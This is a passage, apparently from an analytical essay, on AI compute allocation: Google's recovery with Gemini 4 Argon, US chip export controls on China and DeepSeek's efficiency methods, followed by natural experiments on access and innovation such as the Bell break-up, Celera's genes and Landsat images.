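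For the industry as a whole, the sales move compute from one leading laboratory to another. If Anthropic uses the chips better than DeepMind would have, the frontier may even advance faster. Kan and colleagues estimate that Google's cloud business will earn far more from AI customers and chip sales than the Gemini business earns, and Google can spend that money on more data centres. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is also a founding investor in Discovery Loop, a start-up founded by former Google researchers, and will supply its cloud compute, according to Fortune (2026).

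Kan and colleagues put the odds that Google would again build the best model at "basically zero". Less than eight weeks later, on 30 September, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave it 53 points on an index of general ability, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's previous model larger than its Flash models had scored 30.

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
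|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 30 | 53 | 53 |
| Terminal Bench 4 (tasks for AI agents) | 4% | 57% | 59% |
| Output tokens per index task | – | 62,000 | 27,000 |

Argon generated more than twice as many tokens as Astra for the same score, so Google may need more inference compute to match OpenAI. When Google released Argon to the public, it cited the model's first place on the Vals Index, which weights tasks by their share of the US economy. Argon scored 68.9%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.0% and Astra scored 63.1%, according to Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads*. Meta's and SpaceXAI's models were further behind, although Kan and colleagues had thought both companies would probably pass Google by the end of the year.

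The forecast was wrong, or at least far too confident. Argon shows that a company with a very large stock of chips can fall behind and recover within a year. A smaller developer that had made the same mistake about coding might have run out of money before it recovered. Argon doesn't show that Google now divides its compute well, and the new leadership hardly deserves all the credit, because Google said it had begun training Gemini 4 before August.

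### US limits on chips for China

Google could change its chip allocation by moving people and budgets, whereas Chinese developers face limits set by a foreign government. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China, and it has usually refused them for the best chips.

| Date | Rule | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips that exceed limits on both computing speed and the speed of links to other chips | Blocked Nvidia's A100 and H100; Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, with slower links |
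| October 2023 | Removed the link-speed test and tightened the limits on computing performance | Blocked the A800 and H800; Nvidia designed the much slower H20 |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment | Made it harder for China to produce its own AI chips |
| January 2025 | Worldwide limits on exports of advanced chips | The government withdrew the rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect |
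| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Sales stopped, and the government agreed in the summer to license them again |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200, a stronger chip than the H20 | Opened a legal route to chips about as fast as the H100, under conditions |

The details of a rule affect what a developer can do. An H20 has about 15% of the H100's peak speed at 16-bit precision, so matching one H100 in training takes six or seven H20s. But the H20 can read its memory faster than an H100, and memory speed often limits how fast a chip can generate text for users. The H20 therefore left Chinese companies much better able to run models than to train them.

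Washington loosened the limits as well as tightening them, so there is no single date after which Chinese developers were simply cut off.

### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from about four to 14 months. The lag was somewhat shorter for the four open-weight models from 2026 in the earlier comparison, which were all Chinese and trailed by an average of 5.5 months. Amodei estimates a longer American lead of six to 12 months, perhaps because he gives weight to things that benchmarks don't measure.

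Kimi K2.5 trailed GPT-5 by less than six months, a shorter lag than the difference in training compute alone would predict. GPT-5 used an estimated eleven times as much. If compute grows fivefold a year, that difference corresponds to about 18 months of progress, or 10 to 11 months if methods also improve threefold a year.

Chinese developers complain about a lack of compute. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview with the Chinese publication *Waves* that the ban on advanced chips was the problem and that money never had been. He also thought that Chinese laboratories needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result: twice as much because their training was less efficient, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. If compute grows fivefold a year, it takes about ten months to grow fourfold. DeepSeek wrote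 in its report on its V3.2 model (2025) that the model knows less about the world than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute.

Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research on the next generation. This would make the gap in research compute wider than the gap in total compute. Companies that are behind have a reason to blame chips they can't buy, but DeepSeek's explanation is specific and fits the scaling laws, since broad factual knowledge depends heavily on model size and training text.

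### Did scarcity make DeepSeek more inventive?

DeepSeek became the standard example of innovation with scarce chips after it released V3 in December 2024. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says the company trained the model on 2,048 H800 chips, using 2.788 million chip-hours in total. That works out to about 57 days. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run cost $5.6 million.

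DeepSeek kept the cost down in several ways. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process and take less memory. Its engineers also arranged the work so that chips could exchange data and calculate at the same time, and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 for communication.

This last method shows the effect of scarcity most clearly. Nvidia had slowed the links between H800s to comply with the 2022 rule, and DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to hide the delay. A company with H100s would have had less reason to do so. The other methods would have saved any company money. Models that use only some of their parameters had existed for years, partly thanks to Shazeer's work at Google, which was not short of chips.

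The $5.6 million also understates V3's cost because it leaves out the earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek's report acknowledges. If the final run took the same share of R&D compute spending as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, the total would have been between $25 million and $58 million. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei argued that V3 was roughly in line with the existing trend of falling costs. He competes with DeepSeek and favours the controls, but models of a given quality were already getting much cheaper every year.

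DeepSeek also had more chips than the run suggests. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, had bought about 10,000 A100s before the first rule. Other Chinese companies stockpiled chips too, and they could legally buy H800s for a year. A chip bought in 2023 still works in 2026, so each rule takes years to have its full effect.

There are other ways around the controls:

- **Smuggling.** In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000. If these were mostly H100s, they came to more than a third of OpenAI's fleet at the end of that year, though divided among many buyers.
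- **Renting abroad.** Chinese companies can use advanced chips in other countries. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives, trained a model in a data centre there and taken the results home.
- **Distillation.** Answers from American models can replace some of the work that would otherwise take compute.

All of this makes China a poor test of what a real shortage does. The evidence still fits a mixture of the two claims about scarcity, in which the shortage redirected some effort towards efficiency, which recovered part of the loss. If scarcity had spurred enough innovation to make up for the missing chips, at least one Chinese developer should have reached the frontier by now, but none has led the *Epoch Capabilities Index* since 2023. Models like Kimi K2.5 are also closer to the frontier than they would be if scarcity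 had simply held Chinese developers back in proportion to their compute.

The effect on the frontier is harder to judge because American companies set it. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a developer 5.5 months behind trains with about 2.1 times less compute. So if the controls cut a Chinese developer's largest run by more than half, that developer might have caught up or gone ahead with unrestricted access to chips. In that case, the controls slowed the frontier, or at least removed a rival that could have made American companies move faster. But a company can't keep gaining by copying the leader once it has caught up, so the last few months of the gap are probably the hardest to close.

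But American laboratories may have gained ideas and hardware from China's chip shortage. DeepSeek published its methods, and OpenAI and Google could use them on far more chips. Other buyers could also get the chips that Nvidia couldn't sell in China. Nobody knows how many of DeepSeek's methods the American laboratories would have found anyway.

Chinese-made chips have been a slower way around the supply restrictions. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after failing to train it on chips from Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference. If the report is right, the delay came from unreliable chips, slow connections between them and weak software, which better training methods would not have fixed quickly.

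### China's idle data centres

While leading developers lacked chips, other chips in China went unused. Chen (2025) reported in *China built hundreds of AI data centers to catch the AI boom* that Chinese local governments and companies announced more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT appeared. Chinese media estimated that up to 80% of the new capacity was unused. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the centres were using 20 to 30% of their capacity. Both figures are rough, and neither describes the data centres of large companies such as Alibaba, which were busy.

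Many of the builders had little experience with AI. Some wanted subsidies, cheap land or a project that would please their superiors. Others built in western China, where electricity is cheap, and then found that customers wanted chips near the big eastern cities, because data takes time to travel. Many operators had also expected to rent out chips for pretraining, but after DeepSeek's success more companies used existing models and mainly needed inference.

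An idle centre with 500 chips is little help to a developer that needs 10,000 in one place. Combining 20 such centres is difficult because they bought whatever chips they could get, including several generations from Nvidia and others from Huawei and smaller Chinese makers. Newer training methods can tolerate slow links between sites, but engineers still have to adapt programs written for Nvidia's software, CUDA, before they can run on Huawei's, CANN.

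Mixing fast and slow chips also wastes capacity. A group of 500 chips that work at full speed and 500 that work at 40% of it has the capacity of 700 fast chips. If every chip gets the same amount of work at each step, the fast ones wait for the slow ones, and the group performs like 400 fast chips. That loses 43% of the capacity, even if all the chips are in one building. Engineers can give the slow chips less work, but they then have to measure each type's performance, balance its memory and make sure that small differences in arithmetic don't spoil the result. A large company might do this for a fleet that it will use for years, but it is hardly worth doing for spare chips rented for a few months.

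The central government has tried to connect these centres. Its 2022 "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme directs data-centre construction to national hubs and links western sites to eastern customers. In 2025, the industry ministry published a plan to connect public computing centres across the country by 2028, using common standards. Reuters reported that the government also wanted to sell spare capacity through a national cloud service involving the state telecoms companies. Officials had started to examine new projects more strictly, and local governments had cancelled more than 100 of them in 18 months.

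A national exchange could make catch-up much faster. If centres that are busy a quarter of the time became busy three-quarters of the time, their useful output would triple without any new chips. Universities and small companies would benefit most, since most of their jobs are small enough to run in one centre.

An exchange would help less with a very large training run. It can find buyers for idle hours, but someone who wants thousands of similar chips for three months still has to outbid or displace everyone else using them. Google Brain's credit market had the same limitation, although its chips were well connected and belonged to one company. In China, the government could order the centres to reserve their chips for one developer. The centres would then no longer have to reach an agreement, but the engineers would still have to work with a mix of chips.

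## Natural experiments in other technologies and in science funding

Chinese developers lost access to the best chips, but we can't observe how they would have done with full access, and American developers differ from them in too many other ways to serve as a comparison. Natural experiments solve this problem because an outside event, such as a court ruling or a price cut, changes conditions for one group but not for a similar one, and researchers can compare what happens to each.

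Most of the studies below use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that after a ruling, patents rise from 100 to 150 a year in the field it affects and from 100 to 130 in a similar field it doesn't affect. If the two fields would otherwise have grown alike, 30 of the 50 extra patents would have come anyway, and the ruling accounts for the other 20. Researchers therefore check whether the fields grew alike before the ruling. This check isn't possible for trends within AI since 2024, because chip ownership, spending and training methods all changed together and no comparable group of laboratories escaped the changes.

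### Opening Bell's patents and breaking up the company

The Bell System, whose parent company was AT&T, once ran most of the American telephone network. It also made its own equipment and owned Bell Laboratories, where researchers invented the transistor. A 1956 decree that settled an antitrust lawsuit forced Bell to license all its existing patents without charge.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared Bell's patents with matched patents from other companies. Patents cite the earlier patents they build on, so the paper used citations over the next five years to measure follow-on invention. The 2017 working-paper version estimated a 17% increase in these citations, mainly from young and small companies. The main threat to this result is that Bell's patents may have covered unusually promising inventions that would have attracted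 more citations after 1956 anyway. Matching guards against this only if the other companies' patents were equally promising.

The lasting gain came only in markets outside telecommunications. Bell kept its telephone monopoly, and as late as 1982 it bought 92% of its equipment from its own factories, so a newcomer with a free licence to make telephone equipment had few potential customers. An AI start-up that can download an open-weight model but can't rent enough chips to serve customers has a similar problem.

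In 1974 the US government sued again, because Bell had refused to connect competitors' equipment and long-distance services to its local networks. Under a settlement that took effect in 1984, the local networks became seven separate companies, which had to treat all long-distance carriers equally. AT&T kept the long-distance business, the factories and the larger part of Bell Laboratories. Some of the laboratories' staff moved to Bellcore, a new company that did research for the local networks.

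Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared the number of patents by American inventors in 232 narrow technology groups where Bell had been active with the number in 6,144 other groups in the same wider fields. The two counts moved together from 1970 until the break-up was announced in 1982, and then diverged.

| Measure | Change after the break-up |
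|---|---|
| All patents in Bell's technologies | +19% (95% interval 7 to 31%) |
| The same, without Bell's own patents | +21% |
| Patents of Bell and its successors | −24% |
| Their patents among the most cited 10% in their field | +37% |
| Number of different technical approaches with new patents | +7% |

About half of the extra patents came from companies that already had patents in the same field. Watzinger and Schnitzer conclude that a break-up helps most when experienced firms are ready to enter the market.

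They also examined other possible causes. The United States had begun to allow software patents in 1981 and had changed its rules for data services in 1980. Without software and data patents, the increase was still 16%. A new patent court opened in 1982, which may have encouraged companies to patent more of what they invented. But telecommunications companies other than Bell also raised their research spending, from about 4% to 6% of sales, so the increase in patents probably came at least partly from more research. One remaining problem is that these companies may have hired engineers away from the comparison fields, which would have lowered patenting there and exaggerated the effect.

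The estimate for Bell itself is weaker, because no other company was much like it. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared Bell with a weighted average of the patent counts of IBM (49%), Kodak (40%) and General Electric (11%), which had matched Bell's record until 1981. The government dropped its antitrust case against IBM on the day it announced the Bell settlement. If IBM patented more as a result, the comparison overstates Bell's decline.

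The break-up of Standard Oil in 1911 had a similar effect. Patents in oil-related technologies rose by 14.9% compared with other technologies (95% interval 5 to 25%). Standard Oil had used its control of oil transport against rival producers and refiners, much as Bell had used its local networks.

Both cases separated a bottleneck from the businesses that depended on it, and most of Bell Laboratories stayed together. They are therefore better evidence about the AI Now Institute's proposal to separate compute from model development than about dividing OpenAI's chips among ten owners. The comparison is imperfect even for that proposal. Bell shut its competitors out, while Google rents and sells chips to Anthropic, so a separation would have less exclusion to undo. Bell was also close to a pure monopoly, whereas AI already has several close rivals, and under the inverted-U relationship between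 competition and innovation, more competition helps innovation most near monopoly.

### Access to genes and satellite images

The publicly funded Human Genome Project, which began in 1990, had to put every gene it sequenced into the public domain. In 1999 a private company, Celera, began sequencing the genome too. From 2001 to 2003 Celera charged for access to genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for the data, although they knew all of it would be free by 2003.

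Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, found that Celera's 1,682 genes averaged 1.2 scientific publications each by 2009, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. But this comparison could be misleading, because the public project had targeted some genes of known medical value first, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, which left Celera with less interesting ones.

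Williams therefore made two more comparisons. One followed the same genes before and after Celera's restrictions on them ended. The other looked only at Celera's genes and compared the 1,047 that the public project sequenced in 2002 with the 635 it sequenced in 2003. Earlier scientific interest in a gene did not predict which year it was sequenced, so the year was close to random. Overall, Celera's restrictions reduced later research and the development of genetic tests by about 20 to 30%.

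The genes that became free in 2003 caught up in new papers per year, but knowledge about them stayed behind. The results were consistent with a permanent loss of one year of research for each extra year of restriction. This one-off delay suggests that a temporary restriction on data can postpone later discoveries by about as long as the restriction lasts.

The total loss to genetics may have been smaller, because scientists who avoided a Celera gene may have studied a free one instead. Williams also warns that her results don't show whether Celera's entry was harmful overall. After Celera announced its plans in 1998, the public project moved its target completion date from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credited the competition. If Celera entered because it could sell exclusive data, the same rights may have sped up the sequencing of the genome while slowing research on individual genes.

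Satellite images provide a cleaner test of access, because the satellites were already in orbit. NASA launched the first Landsat satellite in 1972. From 1985 a private operator ran the programme, charging $4,400 per image and prohibiting sharing. In 1995 the government took the programme back, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images freely.

*Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) divided the Earth's surface into blocks about 115 miles across. Clouds and technical faults had left some blocks with many good images by 1985 and others with few. Cheaper access should matter most where there were good images to buy, so the well-photographed blocks formed the affected group. After 1995, papers about these blocks increased about threefold compared with the other blocks, and highly cited papers about sixfold. Both increases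 start from very low numbers, as the average was 0.15 papers and 0.0019 highly cited papers per block per year.

The main alternative explanations are that the affected blocks received more new images after 1995 or were in countries where science was growing anyway. Nagaraj and colleagues found that new images didn't explain the result, and that it held when they excluded China. Landsat papers also increased faster than other papers about the Earth and the environment.

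Many of the new authors worked at lower-ranked universities or in poorer countries. Papers by newcomers were 15% more likely than papers by earlier Landsat users to study a place nobody had studied with the images before. Nagaraj and colleagues present these two findings as descriptive, because they didn't use the comparison between blocks to establish the cause.

### Cheap computing for start-ups and universities

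Until 2006, a company that wanted to run a popular website had to buy servers before it knew whether anyone would visit. That year, Amazon began renting out storage and computing power in small amounts. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) compared start-ups in industries that benefited most, such as online shops and social networks, with those in industries that benefited less.

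First funding rounds in the affected industries shrank by 20% on average, and each venture capital firm nearly doubled the number of first investments it made per year. The firms backed younger and less experienced founders and were more likely to stop funding a company after the first round. More of these start-ups failed, but those that reached a second round had risen nearly 20% more in value than similar companies elsewhere. Ewens and colleagues therefore think that cheap computing led investors to fund more companies with a small chance of a large success, rather than just worse companies.

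Amazon hadn't announced its plans in advance, so founders and investors had little chance to prepare. The same investors also behaved differently in the two groups of industries, so the arrival of new investors can't explain the whole change. A more serious problem is that the years after 2006 also brought smartphones and the rapid growth of social networks, which could have made online businesses more attractive even without cheap servers.

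The cloud made it cheaper to start a company but did little to reduce the cost of building a large one. In the industries it affected, companies that survived for at least three years raised as much money in total as before. Dropbox, a file-storage company founded in 2007, kept its customers' files on Amazon's servers until 2015, then moved them to its own machines to save money. An AI start-up can test a product on rented chips, but renting doesn't remove the cost of a frontier training run.

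The share of investment in complex technologies, where early tests cost more and reveal less, also fell. The number of such projects may not have fallen, because total investment could have grown. But venture capital spent on one project can't be spent on another, and cheaper experiments in one field can make expensive ones elsewhere less attractive.

Studies of university supercomputers are less convincing because no sudden change affected some universities by chance. In *Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities* (2014), Apon, Ngo and colleagues examined whether departments produce more research from the same resources when their university has a powerful computer. According to HPCwire's *Making the case for HPC just got easier* (2015), chemistry departments with access to one of the world's 500 fastest machines were twice as efficient as those without, and civil engineering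 departments with access were 35% more efficient.

Universities that can afford supercomputers probably also have better staff, equipment and students, which may explain any apparent benefit from the supercomputers. This explanation is hard to dismiss because Apon and colleagues found a benefit in history, where few researchers need a supercomputer. They found none in computer science, although far fewer computer scientists needed large amounts of compute in 2014 than do now.

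An earlier study by Apon, described in the University of Arkansas' *Supercomputers Increase Research Competitiveness*, found that universities that bought a supercomputer but didn't keep it up to date saw their publications and federal funding fall after only two years. Public compute programmes for AI would have the same problem, probably sooner, because AI chips improve so fast.

### Small grants and small teams

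If larger grants produced more than proportionally larger results, funding agencies would do best to concentrate their money. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, tested this with 374 Canadian researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution. They fitted the formula

I = a × F^b

where I is a researcher's scientific impact, F is the size of the grant and a is a constant. If b is below 1, doubling the grant less than doubles the impact. For the number of papers, b was 0.40 in animal biology, 0.84 in chemistry and 0.39 in ecology and evolution. For citations, chemistry reached 1.14, but this was statistically indistinguishable from 1.

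Fortin and Currie calculated that two researchers with half the money each produced 20% more high-impact papers than one researcher with all of it. In the earlier model of a race for one discovery, where splitting a budget among n laboratories multiplies the discovery rate by n^(1−t), this corresponds to t = 0.74. Returns then diminish more slowly than at the 0.5 used in most of the earlier examples, so splitting a budget brings a smaller gain. A split could easily slow discovery if successor companies duplicated much of one another's work.

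This isn't a natural experiment, because agencies choose whom to fund. Better researchers may win larger grants, which would make big grants look more productive than they are. But some scientists need more money because their equipment is expensive, which would make big grants look less productive. Fortin and Currie also followed researchers over time and found that those whose grants grew didn't publish more on average. That makes the result more believable, but only for the grants they studied. Those grants were small, and the productivity curve seemed to change at around $16,000 to $25,000 a year, so the result doesn't support conclusions about a laboratory that spends billions.

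Small groups also seem to do a different kind of work. Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. Wu and colleagues used a score that compares how later work cites a paper and the older papers it relied on:

D = (nᵢ − nⱼ)/(nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

Here nᵢ is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its sources, nⱼ the number that cite both, and nₖ the number that cite only the sources. If six later works cite only the paper, two cite both the paper and its sources, and two cite only the sources, the paper scores (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. A score near 1 means that the paper replaced what came before it, and a negative score means that it mostly extended earlier work.

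Small teams tended to get higher scores, and large teams tended to develop existing ideas. The effect already appears as teams grow from one to ten people, according to The Conversation. The sociologist John Walsh suggests there that small teams take more chances because they have less money and fewer careers at stake. Evans says in the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech* that he wants funders to support many small and "largely disconnected efforts".

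Team size may not be the cause, however. People who already know what they want to build often form larger teams than people who don't. Splitting up a team of 100 engineers who are scaling up a known method wouldn't necessarily produce new ideas. Owen-Smith, an outside researcher quoted in The Scientist, thinks science needs both large and small teams.

### Who gained from wider access

The most consistent result of the natural experiments is that wider access produced more follow-on work, often from new people. It also increased the variety of work, though the evidence for this is less direct. But most of the studies measure how people used resources that someone else had already paid for. For example, opening the Landsat archive gave geographers more data to study but did not speed up the launch of the next satellite.

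Access to a technology did little where outsiders lacked something else they needed. Free patents brought no lasting gain in telephone equipment while Bell controlled the customers. A developer that has an open-weight model may still lack chips, good data or skilled staff, in which case more open models won't help it much.

The expensive projects themselves, at Bell Laboratories and the Human Genome Project, also seem to have sped up. Ian Ross, the president of Bell Laboratories, said that ideas became products about 30% faster after the break-up, and AT&T's research budget rose from about $2 billion to $2.7 billion by 1988. Pressure from rivals was the likely cause in both cases, which fits economic models in which close competitors make a leader work harder. However, Ross was not a neutral witness, and some observers may have given Celera too much credit for speeding up the genome project.

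Frontier AI should gain more from follow-on work than satellites do. Google or OpenAI can use a university's new training method in its next model, whereas a deforestation paper based on satellite images doesn't improve the satellite's camera. Wider access could therefore speed up frontier development indirectly, provided the researchers who gain access publish methods that also work in large models.

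The Bell result gives a rough idea of how large such a gain might be. Suppose splitting the leading companies' compute ten ways sped up progress in methods by 19%, the same as the increase in patenting in Bell's technologies. If better methods had been tripling the effect of each FLOP every year, they would now multiply it by 3.7 a year. The frontier would then need about 11 years to make up the 10-month delay from the smaller training runs. The earlier estimate that it might take only one year assumed that the successors would find methods 3.2 times as fast. Patents are a crude measure of progress, and the Bell break-up was a different kind of split, but neither historical break-up produced an increase anywhere near that large.

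### When only one large machine will do

PLOS, which published the Canadian grant study, notes on its blog that large grants are indispensable for some projects. Particle physics has the clearest examples. CERN, the European physics laboratory, ran an electron–positron collider until 2000 that reached an energy of about 209 gigaelectronvolts. It would have needed about 216, or about 3% more, to make a Higgs boson together with a Z boson, which was the main way such a machine could have found the Higgs. Physicists didn't find the Higgs until 2012, with the more powerful Large Hadron Collider.

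Ten colliders, each with a tenth of the Large Hadron Collider's energy, would not have found the Higgs boson, however many people worked on them. Physicists therefore concentrate money on the collider and spread out the research. Two teams, ATLAS and CMS, built their own detectors on the collider's ring, and each found the Higgs independently. Thousands of scientists from many countries share the results.

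A project can also be very expensive without needing one large machine. Members of the Human Genome Project consortium could sequence different parts of the genome in their own laboratories and combine the results. The project's total cost was a reason to coordinate the work, but not to put all the machines in one place.

Frontier training runs lie somewhere between these two cases. Like a collider, a run needs a lot of equipment working together. But the scaling laws show no sharp threshold like the one that stopped CERN's older machine. If compute grows fivefold a year, a developer whose largest run is 3% too small reaches the required size about a week later, and one with a tenth of the required compute reaches it in 17 months. Several owners can also train a model together on chips at different sites, with some loss of efficiency, whereas two weak colliders can't be combined into a strong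 one.

Thresholds may still matter for particular abilities, such as finishing a long task without a mistake, and for methods like sparse attention that help only in large models.

Much of the search for training methods has been closer to the sciences funded by small grants. But if the amount of hardware this search needs keeps growing as it has in Barnett's data, AI research will become more like particle physics.
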